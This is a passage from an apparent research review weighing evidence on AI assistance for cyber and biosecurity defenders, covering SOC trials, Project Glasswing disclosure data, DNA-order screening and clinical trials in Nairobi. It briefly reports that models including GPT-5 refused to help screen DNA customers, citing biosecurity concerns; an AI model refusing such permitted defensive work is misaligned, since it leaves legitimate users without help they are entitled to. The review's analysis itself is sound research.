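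The assistant's evidence was correct, but it was presented as text, which analysts couldn't trust without repeating the searches. The students changed the tool to attach screenshots of the original pages, and use rose to 48% of all tickets over the last four weeks, though the assistant's reasoning had not improved. The first version might well have looked useful in a laboratory trial, where participants are there to use the tool.

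Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's draft text on 98 of the 108 tickets in the study, but they agreed with its verdict on only 72. The assistant rated 70 tickets "uncertain" or "malicious", while the analysts rated only 37 that way. Fifteen of the tickets they cleared came from the same alarm. A service for reaching a private computer over the internet had set it off, and the analysts knew that students often use the service.

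The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30–50% of their time. The evidence is weak because they timed the assisted tickets but had only the analysts' own estimates for unassisted work, and Microsoft's novices had overestimated their savings about sevenfold. One of the three analysts took a median of 20.6 minutes with the assistant, but had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

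In *SherAgent* (2026), ten practitioners in a working security operations center rated an agent that traces how an attack unfolded, and half reported saving more than ten minutes. The researchers had picked people who already checked the agent's results every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using it.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slow start at a multinational company, where two researchers worked for six months with 18 people in and around its SOC. Their first tool for writing database searches relied mainly on the vendor's examples and filled in generic or invented values. It disrupted the analysts' work, and they didn't adopt it.

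Use increased after the researchers added a box for pasting logs and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own cases. Another tool needed to fetch data by itself, but the company's AI rules didn't allow this, so analysts kept entering the data by hand. Hahn and colleagues report no measurements of speed or accuracy. In both SOCs, researchers were available for months to fix whatever annoyed the analysts, support that few buyers of a commercial product can expect.

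### Laboratory and live evidence compared

| | Laboratory trials of Microsoft's tools | Microsoft's studies of live operations | Studies inside one SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Random assignment | Adopters against non-adopters, no random assignment | Usually no comparison group |
| Realism | Set tasks, one session | Real incidents over several months | Real alerts, but analysts choose when to use the tool |
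| Sample | 147 to 181 people, mostly outsiders | 177 organisations in the 2024 study | Up to 45 volunteers |
| Outcome | Time and accuracy per task | Time to close, reopened incidents | Questions asked, text reused, people's own estimates |

The laboratory trials establish cause much better than the other studies, which are much better at showing what happens when people are free to ignore the tool. If a laboratory trial finds a gain on script analysis and a field study finds that analysts often ask about scripts, it is reasonable to think some analysts gain in practice. But the size of the gain can be estimated only from the trial, which can't show how many people will still be using the tool in a year.

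No column shows the share of real attacks that live teams missed. A SOC could halve its MTTR without becoming safer if it closed harmless incidents faster but still missed the same intrusions.

### Whether 23% and 30% agree

The 30% fall in MTTR looks close to the 23% of time that professionals saved in the Security Copilot trial, but there are three reasons to think the similar size is mostly coincidence.

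The live estimate is very imprecise. With a p-value of about 0.05, its 95% interval runs from about zero to more than 50%. Almost any laboratory gain would have fallen inside that interval.

The two figures also measure different things. The laboratory trial measured the time people spent working, while MTTR includes the time an incident waits. If an incident stays open for two hours but needs only 30 minutes of work, a 23% saving on the work is about seven minutes, or 6% of the MTTR. On the other hand, faster work shortens queues. In a simple model with random arrivals and one analyst, the average time an incident stays open is

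1 / (c − a),

where c is the number of incidents the analyst can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive. With a capacity of ten and eight arrivals, the average is 30 minutes. A 23% saving per incident raises the capacity to 13 and cuts the average to 12 minutes, which is 60% less. So the same gain in the laboratory could produce a live gain of 6% or 60%, depending on how busy the team is and why its incidents wait.

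Finally, people in the laboratory had the assistant open in front of them, while working analysts use it on only some incidents. If they used Copilot on 40% of incidents, it would have to shorten those incidents by 75% to reduce the overall average by 30%, unless shorter queues also lowered the average. The timing also differs, since the laboratory gain appeared within a single session and the gain in working teams appeared only in the third month.

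It is still plausible that Copilot reduces MTTR in live operations, but similar numbers from two very different studies are not a good enough reason for a firm to expect a 30% reduction.

### The missing trial

A trial that randomly assigned an assistant within working security teams and measured security as well as speed would settle this question. No such trial appears to have begun in 2026. The university researchers judged controlled experiments not feasible in their SOC, where they wanted to disturb the analysts as little as possible.

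*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports a field experiment with Microsoft's office assistant in workplaces other than security teams, and separately estimates the effects of having a licence and of using the assistant. In telecommunications firms, having a licence cut the time between starting to read an email and replying by about 22 minutes, and using the assistant cut it by about 51 minutes. If the researchers derived the second figure with the usual correction for people who don't follow their assignment, about 44% of licence holders used the assistant. SOC managers can use the licence effect to judge what to expect from a purchase, but the effect of use is a better guide to what training and encouragement might add.

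A security company with many teams could randomise the order in which they receive the assistant. Every team would eventually get it, so staff should be more willing to take part than in a trial with a permanent control group. Assigning whole teams would also limit spillover between colleagues. The trial should run for at least six months, since Microsoft's effect took three months to appear and the university analysts ignored their assistant for the first four weeks.

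Real attacks are too rare for a trial to use the share missed as its main outcome. A trial needs about 290 attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 30% to 20%. If each of the 177 organisations in Microsoft's study had one serious intrusion a year, there would be about 44 in three months. Researchers would need to stage harmless test attacks without warning the analysts. They would probably need more than 290 per group, because results from attacks on the same team aren't independent.

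Studies of working security teams would need to count unopened alerts and the wrong answers that analysts accepted, as well as measure MTTR. A team that spends the time it saves on neglected alerts may catch more attacks without improving its MTTR, while a team that trusts the assistant too much may improve its MTTR but catch fewer attacks.

CSIRO plans a follow-up at eSentire that will use two years of data and examine the analysts' experiences. It should show whether the habits of the first ten months persist. But CSIRO doesn't mention a group working without the model, so the study is unlikely to show how many attacks analysts would have caught on their own.

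## Whether finding flaws faster makes software safer

Trials with volunteers can't show whether attackers achieve less when defenders get better tools, because no real attacker takes part. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, for defensive work only. This project comes closer to answering the question because researchers can follow both defenders and attackers in public records. Software firms publish the flaws they fix, and security agencies record which flaws attackers use.

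The main public record of a software flaw is its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, which describes the flaw and names the affected product. A firm usually publishes the entry together with a patch. Users can then protect themselves by installing the patch, but attackers can also read about the flaw and target people who haven't installed it. Finding more flaws makes software safer only if firms fix them and users install the fixes before attackers exploit them.

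### Who had the model and who did not

Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) studied 13 firms with access. Twelve were launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of routers. These firms make similar products, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment, and could not have had the model at any point because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. Other large Western firms, though a more obvious choice, may have had the model from 2 June, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations without naming them. Oracle, for example, was not a launch partner,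 but its published flaws rose from about 28 per month before the launch to over 700 per month between June and September.

The Chinese firms are also smaller than the Glasswing firms, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they may share abroad. If the government had tightened these rules after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms themselves issued CVEs for 62 flaws per month after the launch, up from 46 before.

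### How Mosk estimated the effect

Mosk used difference-in-differences over the six months before and after the launch. In simplified form, the model is

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month, and "access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. Logarithms turn the comparison into one of proportional growth, which is needed because a typical Glasswing firm publishes far more flaws than a Chinese one.

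The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2. So the Glasswing firms published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown in step with the Chinese firms' counts. They had averaged 29 a month each, so this is roughly 36 more per firm per month.

As one check, Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms up to the end of May and found a rise of about 40%. That is much smaller than 120%, but it covers only the first two months, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also small.

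Another check, which accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, weakens the result more. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, so the comparison may also include the benefit of Opus. When Mosk estimated a separate increase starting in February, the rise linked to Mythos shrank from about 120% to 63%. This probably removes too much, because the launch partners already had Mythos in March and the adjustment attributes that month's gain to Opus. The true effect may lie between the two figures.

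### What the firms found and fixed

The number of flaws found that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. Memory errors roughly doubled. AI finds these most easily because they make a program crash, but flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

It is less clear who found them. The table gives the average number of published flaws per Glasswing firm per month, by finder.

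| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outside researchers | 18 | 54 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |

The eightfold rise in internal finds is the best evidence that Mythos helped. But outside researchers, who didn't have Mythos, account for more of the total rise than the firms' own teams. Mosk found that most of the extra outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. They may be newcomers using publicly available AI, in which case part of the increase has little to do with Mythos. But independent researchers' reports on Chinese products rose by only about a quarter, so public AI tools can't explain the whole increase unless the newcomers concentrated on American firms.

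Established researchers moved to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. The chance of being active in a given month didn't change. Mosk suggests that these researchers brought some of the benefit to software the model had not reached. But part of the decline may have begun earlier, because their reports on Glasswing code were already gradually falling in 2025.

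Firms fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk studied reports sent to firms through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings, and could rule out a slowdown in fixes of more than about 13%. Suppliers of the Linux operating system took a median of one day to pass on fixes, the same as before.

These figures include only flaws that firms have fixed and published. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic says, based on a survey of some of its partners, that they verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms. The two numbers cover different organisations, and firms may never publish flaws in their internal systems, but there is probably still a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

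### Why a smaller share is not fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds. The table shows the results for both comparison groups. The share before the launch differs between the two comparisons because they cover different periods.

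| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (n.s.) |
| Within three months | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (n.s.) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| Before or on the day of publication | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

Mosk considers the decline suggestive but not established, because only 13 firms had access. The Chinese comparison also rests on little data, since only eight Chinese flaws were exploited within three months of publication.

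Mosk, using only the large non-Chinese firms as a comparison, found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws. Suppose firms publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them, or 1.5%. If the firms then publish 800 and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves to 0.75%.

The share of known flaws that have been exploited would fall even if the model had no effect on attackers. Firms often learn of a flaw by catching an attack, so that flaw counts as exploited from the start. A flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has not been used in an attack. Adding many such flaws lowers the exploited share almost automatically, an effect Mosk calls dilution.

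The number would have to fall, say from six to three, to show that defenders found flaws before attackers did. That may take longer than six months, since most of the attacks seen after April were probably developed before the launch. The Glasswing firms also disclose only about four flaws a month that attackers are already using, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

The steady number of recorded attacks is still mildly good news. It would have doubled if attackers had used the new flaws at the old rate. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. Public code for exploiting the Glasswing firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, but recorded attacks did not increase.

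Across all software, the number of exploited flaws is also not growing from year to year despite a surge in CVEs, according to an interview with Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Mosk relied partly on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, so this support is not fully independent, but Mosk found the same pattern using the American government's list alone.

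### VulnCheck's count of fixes

Garrity is much more critical of Glasswing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by 2 November and marked only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and on which ones attackers use, so it benefits if customers think raw counts of flaws mean little. Anthropic, which supplied the numbers, also has a commercial interest because it sells the model.

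*About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines the 37,966 as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Anthropic's models produced, before anyone checked them. The table gives the later stages, from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on the same day.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
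| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |
| Marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

Not every report went through every stage, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an outside check. Only 1,862 had gone through the security firms, so thousands of confirmed findings had not yet reached a maintainer, although some of these are duplicates. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step.

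The figure of 217 understates the number of fixes. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches and its ledger only 202. By November the dashboard's total had reached 629 and the ledger's 217. Anthropic publishes a flaw's details in the ledger only after the maintainers' time to respond has run out, which probably explains much of the gap.

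Garrity also reads a jump in duplicates, from two to over 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" in its ledger to mean that two of its own findings turned out to be the same bug.

Even with these corrections, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That was about double the share in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 97 of 1,596 patched, or about one in 16.

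Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among findings both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%.

Reports that nobody checks before sending them burden maintainers the most. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. Anthropic's advertised 94% accuracy applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as accurate.

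VulnCheck traced 442 of this year's CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed flaws before attackers discovered them.

### How both results can hold

Mosk counts published flaws in the products of 13 large organisations, while VulnCheck counts flaws that Anthropic found in other people's open-source software. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own products never appears in Anthropic's list of findings.

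Microsoft and Google employ security teams who can change the companies' own code, while many of the 680 open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports depend on volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVE numbers for JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. It still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total so far, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

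Suppose a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month. If a model raises the number of real flaws reported to them each month from eight to 40, they will fix ten instead of eight, and the other 30 will wait. A company that can fix 100 a month would fix all 40. Mosk's data may reflect this difference. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published about nine flaws a month both before the launch and from June to September, while Google's total rose from 70 to 671.

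Mosk begins with flaws that firms have already published, usually with a fix, so fixing looks fast, whereas VulnCheck begins with every suspected flaw the model reported, so fixing looks rare. Neither has data on how many users installed the patches. Many organisations install patches slowly, and until they do, a published fix can leave them more exposed than before.

Mosk also acknowledges that the results may not apply to smaller firms, because Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers. Mosk notes too that the Chinese firms had their own AI. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones on security tasks. Mosk therefore estimates the gain from using a better model instead of a weaker one, and the gain over having no AI could be larger.

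### What Glasswing adds to trials of individuals

The Microsoft trials measured how well one person did a set task. Mosk's data cover what happened next, including whether firms kept up with fixing flaws, where outside researchers went and how attackers responded over several months. These are the outcomes that matter for security, and a trial lasting a few hours can't measure them.

Mosk's study doesn't measure human uplift. After a short instruction, Mythos reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guess and returns a report with a working attack. Mosk has no data on staff hours, so the rise in internal finds could mean that each engineer became much more productive, or that firms ran the model over huge amounts of code with few people involved. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the gain may come from the amount of searching rather than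 the model's skill.

Glasswing also gave Mythos only to defenders. The number of exploited flaws stayed steady while attackers lacked the model, so it can't be used as a measure of attacker uplift in a net estimate.

People still do much of the checking and fixing, and a trial could measure uplift in that work. Researchers could take a group of open-source projects that receive similar numbers of reports and randomly assign half of them an AI assistant. They would then count how many real flaws each project's maintainers fixed in three months and how many they dismissed.

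## Whether the findings carry over to public health and biosecurity

Almost all the controlled evidence on AI-assisted defenders comes from computer security and programming. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web on 6 December 2026 found no trial that compared outbreak investigators or public-health officers working with and without AI. The searches did not look separately for laboratory biosafety staff, so a trial of them may exist. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) write in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that it remains unclear which epidemiological tasks can benefit from AI, and that epidemiologists are well placed to test this.

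### Epidemiologists and literature reviewers

The most closely related trial of epidemiologists took place at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute in 2024. Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, gave 31 students and academic staff 45 minutes to analyse an invented dataset. One group used ChatGPT alongside ordinary statistical software, and the other did the whole analysis inside ChatGPT.

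The ChatGPT-only group scored 9.4 out of 17 and the software group 8.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ChatGPT-only group took 38 minutes and the software group 45. But only one of the 15 people in the ChatGPT-only group avoided mistakes serious enough to give wrong results, compared with four of 15 in the software group. That difference could also be due to chance, but across both groups, 25 of 30 people made a serious mistake despite having ChatGPT.

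The researchers had planned a third group without ChatGPT or the internet. They invited 338 people and wanted at least 36 per group, but so few took part that they had to drop one group. They chose the one without AI because it least resembled how people now analyse data. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT helped anyone.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of AI assistance with literature surveillance, which means reading new papers as a disease spreads. Five experienced reviewers at Japan's national centre for infectious diseases summarised and assessed papers on mpox, a viral disease. The trial randomly assigned whether a reviewer got an AI summary of a given paper. Across 20 reviews, the average time was 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After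 adjusting for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 17.3.

Every review in both conditions was accurate, so the trial couldn't test whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably about half of a typical one. Some of the saving may come from translation, because the papers were in English while the summaries and the reviewers' first language were Japanese. However, reviewers in the control condition could use translation software.

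### AI in place of investigators

Most other public-health studies test AI as a replacement for a person, not as an assistant. Contact tracers ask infected people whom they may have exposed. In *Design and Evaluation of Epira*, Asnani, Fazliani and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that conducts these interviews and tested it on 108 patients with measles or gonorrhoea, simulated by a language model. Using a model that a health department could run on its own computers, the system collected 88.9% of the required information and 60.1% of the contacts. The same models without Epira's fixed interview rules collected 31 to 42 percentage points less of the required information, so the design of the tool mattered more than the choice of model.

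No human interviewer questioned the same patients, so it's unclear whether 60% is good. If trained staff would have found 80% of the contacts, a department that switched to Epira would lose a quarter of the contacts its staff would have found. The researchers also had 72 volunteers play fictional patients, and all of them finished the interview. But unlike the volunteers, people who really have gonorrhoea may have reasons to hide a partner.

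There are similar studies of hospital outbreaks and genetic sequences. In *Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations*, an AI tool found 223 of the 292 links between patients that staff had found by reading medical records. In 3.8% of cases, it also found infection routes that staff had missed. The staff and the tool made different mistakes, so together they might do better than either alone, but the comparison doesn't test that. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* tests AI agents on genomic surveillance, which tracks pathogens by sequencing samples from patients, animals or wastewater. The best agents scored about 50%. They often picked the right method but the wrong reference sequences or thresholds, mistakes that an experienced analyst might notice.

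### People who screen DNA orders

According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many commenters on US guidance for screening synthetic DNA orders said that the greatest cost is reviewing false alarms by hand.

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 41 customer profiles based on real researchers, each with an invented order for a dangerous sequence. The models checked each customer's employer, type of institution, email domain and past work, and whether the customer was on any sanctions lists.

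| | Best model | Two human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Time per customer, including human review of the AI report | 2.5 min | 15.6 min |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |

With four flagging decisions per customer, the difference in accuracy is about two decisions out of 164. The time saving is much larger, and only 1.2 of the 2.5 minutes are human work.

This still isn't an uplift trial. The 90.2% is the model's own score, and the researchers timed the human review without testing whether it corrected any errors. The two human screeners were coauthors, one of whom builds screening software professionally. The lead author graded the flags and could often tell which answers came from a model.

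The profiles also describe honest customers. In a small extra test, the researchers invented a firm whose name and web address imitated those of a real Belgian company. Eight of the ten model set-ups took information about the real company as proof that the fake one was legitimate. A malicious buyer might well try the same trick, and a reviewer who spends 1.2 minutes on a report may not notice it.

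DNA screeners would be easier to study than outbreak investigators. A company could randomly assign flagged orders to screeners with or without AI, and add fake customers whose status the researchers already know. Acelas and colleagues recommend testing AI against trained screeners on companies' own orders before relying on it.

### Clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence from live work comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check patient records as clinicians fill them in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

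*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the assistant. Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14).

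The doctors judged written records, and the assistant prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The assistant also needed substantial support from managers. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as those whose software ran silently. Penda then coached staff, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and this support.

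A second trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, to work with or without AI. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without. Failures included patients coming back with the same symptoms. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

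Expert reviewers again judged clinicians' records to be better with AI, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. They also rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. This time the researchers offered no incentives to use the assistant.

The trial may understate the benefit because it began four days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians had probably already used the assistant for weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI gradually triggered fewer red warnings, which suggests they learned from it.

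Penda is closer to real defensive work than most of the security trials in that clinicians used the tool on ordinary patients over several weeks. But the task is different, and although a clinician may be the first to see an outbreak, neither study reports whether clinicians with AI were quicker to notice or report an unusual cluster of cases.

### Why outbreak trials are harder

A large SOC may face thousands of alerts a day, while a city may have less than one outbreak of a given disease a year. *Legionnaires' Disease Outbreaks and Cooling Towers, New York City, New York, USA* lists six community outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, between 2006 and 2015. Investigators never found the source of three. They traced each of the others to a cooling tower, which can spread contaminated mist from a building's cooling system.

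| Outbreak detected | Days until investigators first sampled the right tower | Days until cleaning began | Days until DNA confirmed the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 37 | 40 | 53 |
| July 2015 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| September 2015 | 1 | 4 | 21 |

A phishing trial can have its answer key ready before it starts, but in these outbreaks the answer came three to eight weeks after detection, or not at all. The table also shows that cleaning began about two weeks before the DNA result each time, so an AI tool that sped up the DNA match would have prevented few infections, if any. A tool that pointed investigators to the right tower sooner could have saved up to a month in the first outbreak.

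Several organisations share the work of responding to an outbreak. A hospital tests the patient, a health department interviews cases, a laboratory compares samples and a building's owner cleans the cooling tower. If the investigation has to wait for the laboratory's next run, it won't end sooner because AI saved an epidemiologist three hours. Detecting a new virus early likewise helps only if there are enough tests, treatments and staff to respond.

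Where outbreaks are more common, researchers can randomise whole institutions. UCI Health (2024) describes a trial in 82 American hospitals, half of which had software that automatically reported unusual increases in infections. All the hospitals followed the same response protocol. The software used statistics rather than a language model, so the trial is evidence about early warning in general. Even with 82 hospitals and more than two years, the benefit was not clear-cut (HealthITAnalytics, *Surveillance tool has mixed impact on hospital outbreak response*). COVID-19 reached the United States within months of the start of the trial's main phase.

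Serious harm is also rare in routine care. In the second Penda trial, 0.4% of control patients and 0.3% of patients in the AI group died or went to hospital. A trial would need about 109,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, even if patients of the same clinician had unrelated outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend their trial.

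### A trial with disguised outbreaks

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for repeatable uplift trials with meaningful baselines, and for building the datasets and testbeds before a crisis. One feasible trial would use past outbreaks, because investigators already know the answers.

Researchers would prepare 12 case files from health departments' records, changing names, places and dates. Six would contain an outbreak with a confirmed source, and six would contain a cluster that turned out to be coincidence or a reporting error. Because the model may have been trained on published reports of the outbreaks, the researchers would also need to ask it to identify each disguised file and drop any it identifies correctly.

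Researchers would recruit 90 working epidemiologists and randomly assign half to use an AI assistant, balancing the groups by experience. The control group would have its usual software and the internet, but no AI. Everyone would work on locked-down laptops, and the AI model would stay the same throughout. Researchers would also run the model alone on the same files the participants received.

Each file would cover up to 60 simulated days. Analysts would see only the reports that had arrived by a given day, and could ask for interviews, laboratory tests or samples from a building. A researcher acting as the laboratory or a neighbouring health department would answer after a realistic delay. The delays would preserve some of the waiting that makes real investigations slow, so a tool that only speeds up reading would help little.

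The first main outcome would be the number of simulated days until the analyst names the right source. Analysts who never find it should count as unsolved at day 60, so a tool that helps people solve the hardest files doesn't seem to slow them down. The second outcome would be the false-alarm rate, the share of the six harmless files in which an analyst declares an outbreak. Naming a wrong source should lower an analyst's pay, so that nobody gains by guessing a new one every day.

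With 45 people per group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in the time to identification, or a rise in the false alarm rate from 20% to 35%. These estimates assume moderate variation between files and some similarity among results from the same analyst. Detecting smaller differences in false alarms would require many more people.

Solved outbreaks are probably easier than typical ones, since half of New York's six have no known source. Simulated outbreaks could fill part of this gap. In *Simulation of Legionnaires’ disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA*, detection software found two larger simulated outbreaks but missed a small, slow one. Adding small, slow outbreaks would test whether AI helps analysts with cases that existing software misses. Old records also contain only answers to questions the original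 investigators thought to ask. If an analyst asks for something else, the researchers have to invent the answer.

### What the missing trials mean

People who worry about biological misuse can argue that no research on defenders matches the attacker trials. Attack research includes Amazon's trial with 527 people and a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) counts among the most rigorous tests of AI biosecurity risk so far. Defence research has 20 literature reviews and a comparison with two screeners. On this view, a government deciding whether to allow a powerful biology model shouldn't offset a measured risk with a benefit that nobody has measured. Penda's results give this argument some support, because better records did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health.

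The opposing view is that a lack of measurements doesn't show that AI has no benefit. The absence of outbreak trials reflects their expense and difficulty as well as any lack of promise. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI-enabled real-time surveillance for new pathogens as within reach, and the Belfer Center expects AI-based surveillance to shorten the time between an anomaly and a coordinated response. These are expert forecasts, but the few measurements from literature review and DNA screening also suggest that AI helps.

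The second view is right about the logic, and the first overstates what the attacker trials have found. AI clearly helped novices with biology questions on a computer, but in the laboratory trial slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it. The second view doesn't include an estimate of how large the benefit is, though. The 23% time saving for Microsoft's security professionals doesn't provide one, since much of an outbreak investigation is spent waiting for other people.

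Safeguards against attackers may also reduce the benefit to defenders. Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused to help screen DNA customers, citing biosecurity concerns. As part of its plan to widen defenders' access, OpenAI wants to gather evidence on its models' impact. If it randomised the order in which health departments and DNA companies got access, it could compare those that had the models with those still waiting.

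## Putting defenders' time savings and attackers' success rates in one unit

Microsoft's security professionals took 23% less time with an AI assistant. In RAND's hacking trial, 18 percentage points more novices completed the easiest attack chain with AI than without it. These figures can't be subtracted from each other, because the first is a share of time and the second a share of people. Saved time prevents harm only if analysts use it to stop attacks. A comparison therefore has to estimate how each gain changes the losses from attacks.

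### From saved minutes to undetected attacks

A simple version of the calculation multiplies four numbers:

expected loss = attempts × success × (1 − detection) × loss per success.

Attempts are the attacks launched in a year. Success is the share of them that would work if nobody were watching, and detection is the share of those that defenders notice in time to stop. For a team that works through alerts,

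detection = share of alerts investigated × recall,

so a team that investigates half of its alerts and recognises 80% of the attacks among them stops 40% of attacks.

Cutting the time per alert by a fraction f multiplies the share of alerts investigated by 1/(1 − f), until the share reaches 100%.

In the illustrative example below, the team starts by investigating 37% of its alerts, a figure from a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the security company Vectra AI. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% of the respondents' alerts go unaddressed, although it also gives the share handled as 36%. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports the same 37% from a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by the software vendor Crogl. SANS reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated, which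 would make 37% too low.

Recall is 0.79, the average for unaided analysts in Bono's phishing trial, and the time saving is the 23% that Edelman and colleagues measured. The other inputs are invented: 100 attempts a year, a 30% success rate and a loss of $100,000 per successful attack.

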